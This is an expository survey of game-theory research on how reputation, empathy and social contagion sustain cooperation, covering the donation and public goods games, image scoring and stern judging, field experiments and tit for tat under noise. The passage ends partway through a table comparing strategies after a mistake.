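# Reputation, empathy and social contagion as mechanisms that sustain cooperation

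## Cooperation among self-interested agents and why it needs explaining

Reputation, empathy and social contagion may sustain cooperation among self-interested agents, which can be people, animals or computer programs. In this research, cooperating means giving something up so that somebody else benefits. People cooperate all the time, with strangers as well as relatives, which is puzzling because someone who accepts help and gives none does better than someone who helps in return. If behaviour that benefits the individual tends to spread, helping should die out. Biologists, economists and computer scientists have studied why it often doesn't, and most of them start from the same two games.

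### The donation game and the public goods game

In the donation game one player, the donor, may pay a cost $c$ to give another player, the recipient, a benefit $b$, where $b$ is larger than $c$. A donor who refuses pays nothing, and the recipient gets nothing. When two players each take a turn as donor, Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, give these payoffs to the player whose choice appears on the left:

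| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $b-c$ | $-c$ |
| **Defect** | $b$ | $0$ |

In either column, defecting earns $c$ more than cooperating. With $b=5$ and $c=1$, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn nothing, yet each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. The donation game is therefore one type of prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player always does better by defecting, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

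The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Members contribute to a common pool, which grows by some factor, and everyone then gets an equal share whatever they gave. *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010) analysed a version in which four players start with 20 money units each, and every unit in the pool returns 0.4 units to each player. If all keep their money, each ends with 20. If all give everything, the pool holds 80 and each ends with $0.4 \times 80 = 32$. But a player who gives one unit gets only 0.4 of it back, so each unit costs its giver 0.6, while the group gains $4 \times 0.4 - 1 = 0.6$. If one player keeps all 20 units while the other three give everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

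The two games are close relatives. Giving a unit to the pool amounts to paying 0.6 so that three other people receive 0.4 each.

### How strategies spread, and why defection wins

The problem of cooperation arises even when players can't work out that defection benefits them. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, trace models without rational players to John Maynard Smith and George Price, who in the 1970s studied whole populations of simple individuals instead. Each individual has a fixed strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The biological interpretation is that successful types have more offspring, and the cultural one is that people imitate those who are doing better.

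For a very large population the standard description is the replicator equation,

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \langle\pi\rangle),$$

where $x_i$ is the fraction of the population that uses strategy $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which this fraction changes, $\pi_i$ is what the strategy earns and $\langle\pi\rangle$ is the population's average earnings. A strategy grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less.

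Now let a fraction $x$ of the population cooperate in the donation game while the rest defect, and let everyone be equally likely to meet everyone else. (Modellers call such a population well-mixed.) A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability $x$ and always pays the cost, so it earns $\pi_C = bx - c$. A defector meets cooperators just as often and pays nothing, so it earns $\pi_D = bx$. Putting these into the replicator equation gives

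$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D) = -c\,x(1-x).$$

This is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators decline towards zero from any starting point below 100%. The benefit $b$ does not appear because defectors receive help as often as cooperators do, so increasing it would not save the cooperators. The average payoff, $x(b-c)$, falls along with $x$, even though the strategy with the higher payoff is always the one that spreads.

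Many of the models and simulations in this field use a more concrete mechanism, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, named the pairwise comparison process. Pick two individuals at random, a learner and a model. The learner compares their payoffs and adopts the model's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{model}} - \pi_{\text{learner}})}}.$$

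The intensity of selection, $\beta$, sets how much payoffs affect copying. At $\beta = 0$ the learner copies with probability 1/2, whatever the payoffs. As $\beta$ grows, the learner becomes more certain to copy whoever earns more, however small the gap. At intermediate values, the learner sometimes copies a worse strategy. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) had already used the same formula, with a noise term $K$ in place of $1/\beta$, to allow such irrational choices. The expression comes from statistical physics, so the literature also calls it the Fermi rule. It is still in common use, for example in *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026).

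Copying under this rule does not sustain cooperation either. With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ (a value that *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* uses as consistent with experiments on people), a cooperator who looks at a defector switches with probability 0.73, compared with 0.27 for a defector who looks at a cooperator. In a large population, defection therefore always spreads.

In a small population, cooperators can take over by chance. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco derived the probability of this for finite populations. Their example has 20 individuals and the payoffs of a donation game with $b = 2$ and $c = 1$, plus a constant. When selection is very weak ($\beta = 0.01$), a lone cooperator has a 0.4% chance of taking over, compared with 5% if payoffs made no difference. Ten cooperators have about an 11% chance, compared with 50%. Under stronger selection ($\beta = 0.1$), even ten have practically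 no chance. Luck can therefore delay the spread of defection or occasionally reverse it, but it's a poor explanation for widespread, lasting cooperation.

It is less clear how well the copying rule describes real people. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* fitted several such rules to laboratory data and found that players' choices matched the previous move of their best-earning neighbour about 75% of the time. This is weak evidence of imitation because the best-earning neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected, for whatever reason, would have seemed to be imitating. The rule is best treated as a convenient assumption about how success spreads.

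### Assortment as the way out

The derivation above assumes that cooperators and defectors receive help equally often, which need not be true. Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* that every successful account of altruism relies on cooperators receiving more help than defectors. They split each individual's payoff into what it gets from its own behaviour and what it gets from the behaviour of those around it. Cooperators always do worse than defectors within a mixed group, but they can do better on average across the whole population if they are surrounded by enough extra cooperation to make up for what they lose by helping.

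For a public goods game in groups of $N$, let $e_C$ be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's $N-1$ partners, and $e_D$ the same number for a defector. If each contribution costs its giver $c$ and adds a total of $b$ to the pool, cooperators increase when

$$e_C - e_D > \frac{cN}{b} - 1.$$

Random grouping makes $e_C$ and $e_D$ equal, and cooperation then fails unless a contribution returns more to the contributor than it costs. In the four-player game with 20 units, $b/c$ is 1.6 and the right-hand side is 1.5. Players who give everything therefore need, on average, 1.5 more fellow givers among their partners than players who keep everything, which is a large difference when each player has only three partners. If cooperators meet only cooperators and defectors meet only defectors, the condition holds whenever $b$ exceeds $c$. It never holds if every group contains exactly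 one cooperator.

In the donation game the condition is simpler. Let $r$ be the probability that a cooperator's partner helps, minus the probability that a defector's partner helps. Cooperators do better when

$$rb > c.$$

With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, cooperators must receive help at a rate more than 20 percentage points above the defectors' rate. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule for altruism among kin, in which $r$ is genetic relatedness. Fletcher and Doebeli show that relatedness is only one way to satisfy the inequality. The help can come from anyone, as long as it reaches those who carry the cooperative trait.

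This pattern is usually called assortment, meaning that cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. The inequality also covers the case where meetings are random but help still reaches cooperators because players discriminate between those who deserve it and those who don't.

The condition does not specify where assortment comes from, which Fletcher and Doebeli regard as the real problem of altruism. Agents may choose their partners, so that cooperators seek each other out and drop defectors, or they may stay put and influence each other. Szabó and Tőke placed players on a grid, where each played with its four nearest neighbours and with itself, and copied only from those neighbours. Players could not move or choose partners. With little noise, cooperators still survived in colonies until the reward for exploiting a cooperator reached about 1.85 times the reward for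 mutual cooperation. A snapshot of such a grid would show cooperators beside cooperators, as would be expected from partner choice. The interpretation of much of the evidence on reputation and contagion therefore depends on whether cooperators found together in real life chose each other or influenced each other.

### Conditional cooperation

Many people fall between pure cooperators and pure defectors. They contribute more when others do and less when others don't, and the literature calls them conditional cooperators. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr measured this behaviour directly in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), whereas earlier researchers had inferred it from patterns in their data.

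Their 44 subjects, all students at the University of Zurich, played the public goods game with the same numbers as above: groups of four, 20 tokens each, and 0.4 back to everyone per token given. Each student first decided how much to contribute without knowing what the others would do. Each then filled in a table with 21 rows, stating how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, and so on up to 20. A die roll determined which member of each group would have their table count for real money, while the other three were bound by their first decision. They played only once, so nobody could gain from building a reputation, and a purely selfish player should have written zero in every row.

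Thirteen students, about 30%, did that. Half of the 44 were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. They were not especially generous, since only four matched the others exactly and fewer than 12% of the entries in the group's tables were higher than the average they responded to. Another six students (14%) roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less the more the others gave.

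Fischbacher and colleagues used these tables to explain why contributions decline in almost every repeated public goods experiment. Suppose three players in a group of four each give what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth never gives. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of $(10+10+0)/3 = 6.7$ and gives that in the next round, then 4.4, then 3.0. Contributions fall by a third every round even though three of the four players are willing to match the others. The self-serving bias that the students showed would make the fall faster.

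*Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and again found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free-riding was frequent, and unconditional giving was very rare. But some of the apparent willingness to reciprocate is probably confusion about the game. When experimenters had subjects play against computers, so that nobody else could benefit from a contribution, about half still filled in the table like conditional cooperators.

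### What reputation, empathy and contagion could add

Conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation among themselves but not among free riders, so whether they cooperate depends largely on whom they meet and what they believe about them. Reputation can direct help towards those who help others, if agents know how others have behaved and share a rule for judging that behaviour. Empathy can keep agents from mistaking an error or a difference of opinion for selfishness and refusing to cooperate in response. Through social contagion, one agent's generosity can lead others to be generous to people the first agent never met.

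Unlike reputation and empathy, social contagion does not inherently favor cooperation. Radzvilavicius and colleagues use the term for the pairwise comparison rule, which spreads defection in a well-mixed population. Fowler and Christakis describe a different process, in which people become more generous after seeing generosity, whether or not it pays, but they too found that low contributions spread as well as high ones. Outside the laboratory, contagion is also hard to distinguish from homophily, the tendency to form ties with people like oneself, because both can make friends resemble each other.

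"Empathy" can be emotional or cognitive. Emotional empathy means feeling what another person feels, or being moved by their distress to help them. Much of the psychological literature concerns this kind, and there is substantial evidence that it motivates people to cooperate. Cognitive empathy is the ability to take another person's viewpoint and work out what they know and believe. Models of reputation use this second kind. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob because she has heard that he cheats, while Carl, who is watching, thinks well of Bob. Carl will think Ann has wronged a decent man if he judges her by his own opinion of Bob, but will find her refusal reasonable if he considers how Bob looked to her. To see this, he has to realise that Ann's opinion of Bob may differ from his own, but he needn't feel anything for either of them. Children generally develop this ability between infancy and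 the pre-school years, but adults often fail to use it, especially with people from unfamiliar groups.

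## Reputations that everyone shares, from image scoring to field tests

Reputation is easiest to study when everyone has the same opinion of any given person. The classic models assume this or something close to it, and most experiments that test them show each player's record to everyone.

### From Trivers and Alexander to image scoring

Direct reciprocity, or helping those who have helped you, only works if the same two individuals are likely to meet again. The biologist Robert Trivers introduced the idea as "reciprocal altruism" in 1971 and noted in the same paper that the return might go to a third party. Another biologist, Richard Alexander, developed this thought in books published in 1979 and 1987 and coined the term "indirect reciprocity". He argued that people help those with a record of helping others, so everyone in a group constantly assesses everyone else, and moral systems grow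 out of these assessments. He did not fully specify how this would work.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, turned the idea into a model. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by one when the player helps as a donor and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player's strategy is a threshold $k$, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least $k$. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with $k=-5$ helps everybody and a player with $k=6$ helps nobody.

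Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation had 100 players and 125 random pairings per generation, with $b=1$ and $c=0.1$. Each player took part in only 2.5 interactions on average, far too few for direct reciprocity. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The population started with a random mix of strategies, and after 166 generations every player used $k=0$, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers. This result depended on players taking the recipient's score into account. When Nowak and Sigmund simulated players who looked only at their own score, less than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

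With a small rate of mutation, however, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Where everyone helps, unconditional helpers earn as much as discriminators (players who help only those in good standing), so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them and spread, until discriminators return. Surprisingly, in a simplified version of the model, frequent invasions by defectors protect cooperation. Each failed invasion hurts unconditional helpers most and leaves more discriminators behind, so defectors win only if invasions are rare enough for unconditional helpers to become common by chance in between.

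### How much donors need to know

Nowak and Sigmund also derived a condition for discriminators to resist defectors. Suppose a player's reputation is either good or bad, depending on what the player did the last time they were a donor. Everyone starts with a good reputation. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Discriminators know a recipient's reputation with probability $q$, and otherwise assume it is good.

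Now put a single defector among discriminators. The discriminators all help each other and stay good, so each earns $(b-c)/2$ per round on average. The defector's reputation turns bad after its first turn as a donor. From then on it gets help only from donors who don't know its reputation, and earns $b(1-q)/2$. The discriminators do better if $b-c > b(1-q)$, or

$$q > \frac{c}{b}.$$

The condition $qb>c$ has the same form as $rb>c$ from the previous section, with $r$ replaced by $q$, the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. A discriminator always gets help and an exposed defector gets it with probability $1-q$, so the discriminator's chance of getting help is higher by $q$. With $b=5$ and $c=1$, donors must know the reputation of more than one recipient in five. Nowak and Sigmund describe the condition as Hamilton's rule with acquaintance in place of relatedness.

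Meeting this condition is not enough, because a defector enjoys a good name until its first turn as a donor. There have to be enough later rounds to make up for that. If another round follows with probability $w$, the average number of rounds is $1/(1-w)$, and adding up the payoffs over all rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{1-w} > \frac{bq+c}{bq-c}.$$

With the same $b$ and $c$, an average of more than 1.5 rounds is enough if donors know everybody's reputation. The average must exceed 2.3 rounds if they know half the reputations, and 9 if they know a quarter.

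Discriminators also spread among defectors only if their initial share of the population exceeds $c(2-w)/(bwq)$, which is 49% when donors know half the reputations and play ten rounds on average. The model is therefore a better explanation of how cooperation persists than of how it starts.

Knowing enough people is harder in a large group. In another set of simulations, about ten randomly chosen players saw each interaction and no one else learned about it. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

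### The cost of refusing a defector

Image scoring has a serious flaw. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector loses reputation, just as if the recipient had been generous, and then gets less help from other discriminators. It is therefore unclear why a self-interested player would refuse. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein were among those who studied this problem in 2001, according to Sigmund's 2015 review, *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*.

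Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculate how large the loss is in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Among discriminators, and under any rule that ignores the donor's own earlier reputation, a good reputation is worth exactly $b$ more than a bad one. This is because a reputation lasts until the player's next turn as a donor. Since a player is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, it will on average be a recipient once before then, which brings $b$ if its reputation is good and nothing if it is bad.

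Let $g_C$ be the probability of getting a good reputation by helping a particular recipient, and $g_D$ the probability of getting one by refusing. Helping pays if

$$(g_C - g_D)\,b > c.$$

For discrimination to be stable, this condition must hold for good recipients and fail for bad ones. Under image scoring, $g_C-g_D$ is the same for both, so discrimination can't be stable. With $b=5$ and $c=1$, a donor who refuses a bad recipient saves 1 but gives up a reputation worth 5. The donor would do better to help everyone, but defectors can invade a population that helps everyone.

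This problem does not appear in the derivation of $q>c/b$ because the derivation compares discriminators only with defectors. If nobody ever makes a mistake, discriminators hardly ever refuse to help anyone, so refusing barely lowers their payoff.

### Standing and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a remedy in 1986, before image scoring existed. In Sugden's model, players start in good standing and lose it if they refuse to help someone in good standing, but keep it if they refuse someone in bad standing. Nowak and Sigmund thought this was probably close to how people behave, but they preferred the simpler rule of image scoring, partly because standing is vulnerable to errors of perception. Someone who sees a refusal may not know whether the recipient deserved it, and the mistaken judgment can spread.

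Sugden's rule is one of many possible assessment rules, also called social norms, by which observers turn an action into a good or bad reputation. A first-order rule depends only on whether the donor helped. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order rule depends on the donor's own reputation as well. With two possible actions and two possible reputations for each player, a third-order rule must assign a good or bad reputation in each of $2\times2\times2=8$ situations, so there are $2^8=256$ such rules. Donors can use the two reputations in 16 ways to decide whether to help, which gives 4,096 combinations of assessment rule and donor strategy.

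Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through these and in 2004 identified eight assessment rules that can sustain nearly full cooperation, now known as the leading eight. All of them agree on five situations. Helping a good recipient earns any donor a good reputation, refusing a good recipient earns any donor a bad one, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. They differ in the other three, and every possible combination of answers appears once. Glynatsi and colleagues list them as follows:

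| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1, standing** | good | good | bad |
| **L2, consistent standing** | bad | good | bad |
| **L3, simple standing** | good | good | good |
| **L4** | good | bad | good |
| **L5** | bad | good | good |
| **L6, stern judging** | bad | bad | good |
| **L7, staying** | good | bad | bad |
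| **L8, judging** | bad | bad | bad |

The list does not include image scoring or any other first-order rule. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, proposed a rule called staying because theorists had not yet agreed on how observers should judge donors who refuse to help bad recipients. Under staying, a donor's reputation does not change after an encounter with a bad recipient.

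Each of these rules is stable only in the sense that, while everyone judges by it, no small group can do better by deciding differently whom to help. A different way of judging might still spread. Sigmund notes that if a population contains only followers of simple standing and stern judging, and everyone knows about every interaction, neither rule has an advantage over the other.

### Four ways to judge a donor

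Simple standing and stern judging are the only members of the leading eight that ignore the donor's earlier reputation. Researchers usually compare them with scoring, the two-valued version of image scoring, and with shunning, which approves only of helping the good. Each rule is a two-by-two table that gives the donor's new reputation:

| Scoring | Good recipient | Bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | good | good |
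| **Donor refuses** | bad | bad |

| Shunning | Good recipient | Bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | good | bad |
| **Donor refuses** | bad | bad |

| Simple standing | Good recipient | Bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | good | good |
| **Donor refuses** | bad | good |

| Stern judging | Good recipient | Bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | good | bad |
| **Donor refuses** | bad | good |

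Suppose everyone agrees that Bob is bad, and Ann refuses to help him. Under scoring, Ann becomes bad because she refused. Under shunning, she becomes bad whether or not she helps him. Under simple standing and stern judging, she is good. If she had helped Bob, she would still be good under simple standing but bad under stern judging.

Now Dana, a discriminator, meets Ann. Under simple standing or stern judging, Dana helps her and the refusals stop. Under scoring or shunning, Dana refuses and becomes bad herself, so the next discriminator who meets her will also refuse. Bob's bad reputation has then spread to Ann and Dana, who only followed the rule.

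It takes very few mistakes for this to do a lot of damage. Let everyone be a discriminator, let $h$ be the fraction with a good reputation, and let the public record get a donor's reputation wrong with a small probability $\mu$. Under scoring and shunning, a donor who meets a good recipient ends up good with probability $1-\mu$, and one who meets a bad recipient ends up good only by mistake, with probability $\mu$. In the long run

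$$h = h(1-\mu) + (1-h)\mu,$$

which gives $h=1/2$ however small $\mu$ is, as long as it isn't zero. Discriminators then refuse half the people they meet. Under simple standing and stern judging a discriminator does the right thing in either kind of encounter, so $h=1-\mu$, or 98% with a 2% error rate. This agrees with *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, which reports that scoring and shunning generally can't support cooperation rates above 50%, whereas stern judging does best and simple standing comes close behind.

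Stern judging and simple standing differ in how they treat people who help everyone. With $b=5$ and $c=1$ and no errors, a donor who helps a bad recipient loses 1 under simple standing. Under stern judging the donor also loses a good reputation worth 5. Unconditional helpers left cooperation vulnerable to defectors in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles, and stern judging selects against them much more strongly. Radzvilavicius and colleagues find the corresponding difference in their model. The stable cooperative population contains only discriminators under stern judging, but a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers under simple standing.

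In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) simulated competition between assessment rules among 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had its own third-order assessment rule, and its members could use any of the 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Within a tribe, people copied those with higher payoffs. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. In 500 runs for each value of $b$, stern judging emerged as the dominant rule under several models of conflict, although the tribes could have adopted more complex rules that also consider the donor's past.

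Pacheco and colleagues attribute stern judging's success to its lack of ambiguity. In every encounter, one move earns a good reputation and the other a bad one, so a player can always repair a bad reputation, or lose a good one, at the next encounter. The result depends on competition between groups that each share a single rule, and on reputations being public. If observers disagree about who is bad, stern judging loses most of its advantage.

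### Laboratory tests

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested indirect reciprocity on Swiss students in 2000. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes the experiment, in which eight groups of ten students played under pseudonyms. In each of six rounds, every student was once a donor and once a receiver. Donors could pay 2 Swiss francs to give the receiver 4, and before deciding they saw every earlier decision the receiver had made as a donor. The experimenters told the students that direct reciprocity would be impossible. Students gave anyway, and they gave more often to those who had given to others. In terms of the model, $c/b$ was 0.5 and $q$ was 1, so discrimination could be advantageous.

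All the rules above favour people who have helped good recipients, so we can't tell from this result which one the students were using. The test is how people treat somebody who refused to help a bad recipient. Milinski and colleagues compared scoring with standing in a further experiment in 2001. Many players seemed content to judge donors by their actions alone, which Sigmund suggests may be because keeping track of the recipients' reputations takes too much mental work. He gives eBay as a similar example from online markets. Its rating system adds up customers' satisfaction with their trading partners and ignores the customers' own reputations.

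People appear to use the kind of rule that is unstable in theory. This mismatch may arise partly because the two-valued models are too harsh. In real life a reputation rests on many actions, and someone with a long record of generosity can refuse a cheat without losing much. Sigmund cites Ulrich Berger, who showed in 2011 that a more tolerant form of scoring, which samples two of a recipient's past actions and forgives a single refusal, can sustain cooperation stably. Glynatsi and colleagues, however, think human behaviour largely fits the principles behind the leading eight, though they call the evidence mixed on whether people excuse a justified refusal.

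### Signing up in view of the neighbours

People in a laboratory game see little besides one another's reputations, so they can tell that reputation matters. Yoeli and colleagues, in *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), tested whether being observed affects cooperation in ordinary life. They worked with the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric on a programme that lets the company turn down people's air conditioners when electricity is scarce. People who join contribute to a public good, because they accept some inconvenience to help prevent blackouts for everyone.

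The company invited residents of 15 homeowners' associations to join by writing on a sheet posted in a shared area, usually next to the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and flat number, while others asked only for a code that neighbours couldn't link to anyone. The residents didn't know they were in an experiment. Among the 1,408 whose invitation described the programme as a public good, 3.0% of those with anonymous sheets signed up, compared with 8.8% of those whose sheets asked for names.

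The company's usual incentive, a $25 payment, raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues estimate that matching the effect of the names would have taken $174, but the comparison is loose because it assumes that a payment seven times as large works seven times as well. Even with names on the sheet, more than nine in ten residents didn't join.

Is this reputation at work? If so, being seen should matter most to people who will keep meeting those who see them. The effect was indeed concentrated among such people:

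| Residents | Anonymous sheet | Sheet with names |
|---|---|---|
| **Apartment buildings** | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| **Row houses and individual homes** | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| **Owners** | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| **Renters** | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The increases for residents of houses and for renters were not statistically significant. Owners and renters differ in many other ways, but the pattern became stronger when Yoeli and colleagues controlled for factors such as ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

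A third comparison is less convincing. Another 1,005 residents received invitations that did not mention the public good. Among them, sheets with names raised the sign-up rate only from 6.1% to 8.6%, an increase that was not significant. Yoeli and colleagues take this as evidence that being observed matters when people see participation as a contribution to others. But the sign-up rate on sheets with names was about the same with the appeal to the public good (8.8%) as without it (8.6%). The effect of names differed because the rate on anonymous sheets was half as high with the appeal as without it, and a concern for reputation does not explain that. The difference between the two effects was also only marginally significant ($p=0.098$).

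The experiment is good evidence that people contribute more when their neighbours can identify them, but it doesn't establish whether they did so to protect their own reputation. Residents who read the names of respected neighbours on a sheet may simply have followed their example, which is much harder to do when the sheet shows only codes. This influence, too, should be stronger in buildings where people know each other. Nobody measured whether residents who signed up were treated better afterwards, or whether those who didn't were treated worse. Indirect reciprocity requires observers to treat people according to what they know about them.

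Observers don't always respond to how others have behaved. Yoeli and colleagues mention an experiment that linked a public goods game to a series of prisoner's dilemmas, so that players could respond to each other's contributions. Contributions were high in the United States, but students in Romania saw no such benefit because they did not penalise players who had contributed little.

### Sharing after misfortune in Kamchatka

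In *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016) measured the second step directly. In 2011 they ran games with 136 people in three villages on the Kamchatka Peninsula in northeast Siberia, where people depend on fishing, hunting and gathering. About 85% of the players were indigenous. Players earned roughly a day's wage.

Players were in groups of five, or occasionally four. In each round everyone had 50 "hours" to divide between working alone, which earned 10 rubles an hour, and working with the group, which earned 20 rubles an hour for the group as a whole. In a group of five, an hour of group work brought each member 4 rubles, which left the person who gave it 6 rubles worse off than if they had worked alone. After five rounds, players could also share their earnings with others for eight more rounds. In three of the four versions,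 a die also picked one member of each group to lose everything that round, as if they had fallen ill or their catch had spoiled. That player then had only what the others chose to give.

The versions differed in what players knew when they decided whether to share. Letters stood for the players, so nobody could tell which neighbour had done what. The letters changed every round in most versions but stayed the same in the reputation version, so each letter built up a record. Players learned only totals, not who had given to whom, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

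Those who suffered a loss received 162 rubles on average when the others knew nothing of their behaviour, 153 when the others knew how much they had contributed in that round, and 259 when the letters carried a reputation. In the reputation version, unlucky players received another 5.66 rubles from the others for each hour they had given to group work, and another 1.16 for each ruble they had shared in the previous round. Both effects are indirect reciprocity, since people saw who had been generous and helped them more when they were in need. Only 29 people in six groups played that version, so the exact figures are uncertain.

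Yet none of the four versions significantly changed how much players contributed to group work, once Howe and colleagues had controlled for how cooperative each player was at the start. Players had given about 40% of their hours in the opening rounds.

The payoffs explain why. A player had a 20% chance of losing everything and an 80% chance of keeping the round's earnings. An hour of group work therefore returned $0.2\times5.66+0.8\times4\approx4.3$ rubles on average, while an hour of working alone returned $0.8\times10=8$. For group work to match that, the others would have had to give an unlucky player 24 rubles for each hour of it, more than four times the 5.66 they gave. The villagers rewarded a good reputation, but by much less than it cost to earn one. Howe and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found larger effects because they made rewards and punishments unusually powerful,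 often letting a player spend one unit to change someone else's earnings by three.

Self-interest doesn't explain the sharing very well either. A ruble given away returned 1.16 rubles only if the giver was the one to suffer a loss in the next round, so the expected return was about 0.23 rubles. Players also gave generously to unlucky people whose past behaviour they couldn't see. Howe and colleagues attributed this to a local norm of helping those in need, which players brought from the village into the game.

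## Misunderstandings in repeated dealings and what empathy does about them

Two people who deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without a public record, because each can respond to what the other did last time. But they still have to interpret each other's actions, and a missed appointment caused by bad luck can look selfish.

### How one mistake undoes tit for tat

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in which experts' programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit for tat won both, the second in a field of 62 entries (Rumble, Willcox and colleagues, 2022, *Beyond Reciprocity*). It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. But the programs never made a move by mistake. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat does much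 worse once errors are possible, however rare.

Suppose Ann and Bob both play tit for tat. They cooperate in round 1, but in round 2 Ann defects by mistake. In round 3 Bob copies her defection, while Ann copies the cooperation she saw from Bob in round 2. In round 4 they switch roles, and from then on they take turns punishing each other. In a donation game with $b=5$ and $c=1$, each earns 5 and −1 in alternate rounds, an average of 2 instead of the 4 they earned before the mistake.

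Only another mistake can end this. If the player who is due to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who is due to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until one of them makes another mistake.

To find the long-run result, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a player does the opposite of what they intended, and let $p_t$ be the probability that a player cooperates in round $t$. Each player copies the other's last move except when an error intervenes, so

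$$p_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_t + \varepsilon\,(1-p_t), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_t = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)^t .$$

The second term shrinks to zero, so cooperation falls to one half. With a 1% error rate, cooperation falls to 91% after 10 rounds and 57% after 100. With a 0.1% error rate, the same decline takes ten times as long but still ends at one half. The same equation describes how the share of good reputations fell to one half under scoring, because in both cases people pass on a mistake just as they pass on a real offence.

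The figure of one half is optimistic because it assumes that accidental kindness is as common as accidental harm. If errors only turn cooperation into defection, nothing restores it, and cooperation falls to zero. Psychologists call such errors negative noise. An everyday example is an email lost in a network breakdown. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, describe a graver case, in which a South Korean airliner strayed over the Soviet Union by mistake. Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people on board, and Cold War tensions then escalated briefly but sharply.

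### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

Axelrod had already suggested a remedy, which was to cooperate 10% of the time when tit for tat would defect. Let $g$ be the probability of forgiving a defection in this way. When both players forgive at this rate, the long-run rate of cooperation becomes

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,g}{2\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,g}.$$

A little forgiveness restores most of the cooperation lost to errors. With a 1% error rate, two tit-for-tat players who never forgive cooperate in 50% of rounds in the long run. If they forgive a defection with probability $g=0.1$, they cooperate in 92% of rounds, and with $g=0.3$ they cooperate in 97%.

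How much forgiveness is safe? A player who defects against a forgiving partner saves $c$ now. In the next round the partner's probability of cooperating drops from 1 to $g$, which costs the defector $b(1-g)$ on average. Defecting doesn't pay as long as $b(1-g)>c$, or

$$g < 1-\frac{c}{b}.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, the limit is 80%. Errors lower it very slightly. If another round happens only with probability $w$, $wb$ replaces $b$, so with $w=0.9$ the limit is 78%. The condition again has the form $rb>c$, where $r=1-g$ is the difference that a player's own behaviour makes to the help they receive. Molander likewise concluded that some unconditional generosity is possible without a risk of exploitation. "Safe" here means that a partner who thinks ahead has no reason to defect. At $g=0.1$, someone who defects anyway gets only 0.5 per round, compared with 4 for a cooperator.

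Another remedy is contrition. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation without retaliating in turn. This is the logic of Sugden's standing rule, under which refusing to cooperate with someone in bad standing is no offence. A third remedy, usually called Pavlov, is to repeat the previous move if the result was good and switch if it was bad. The table shows what happens after Ann's mistake in round 2 when both players use the same strategy. C stands for cooperation, D for defection, and Ann's move is listed first.

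| Round | Tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| **2 (Ann's mistake)** | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| **3** | C, D | C, D | D, D |
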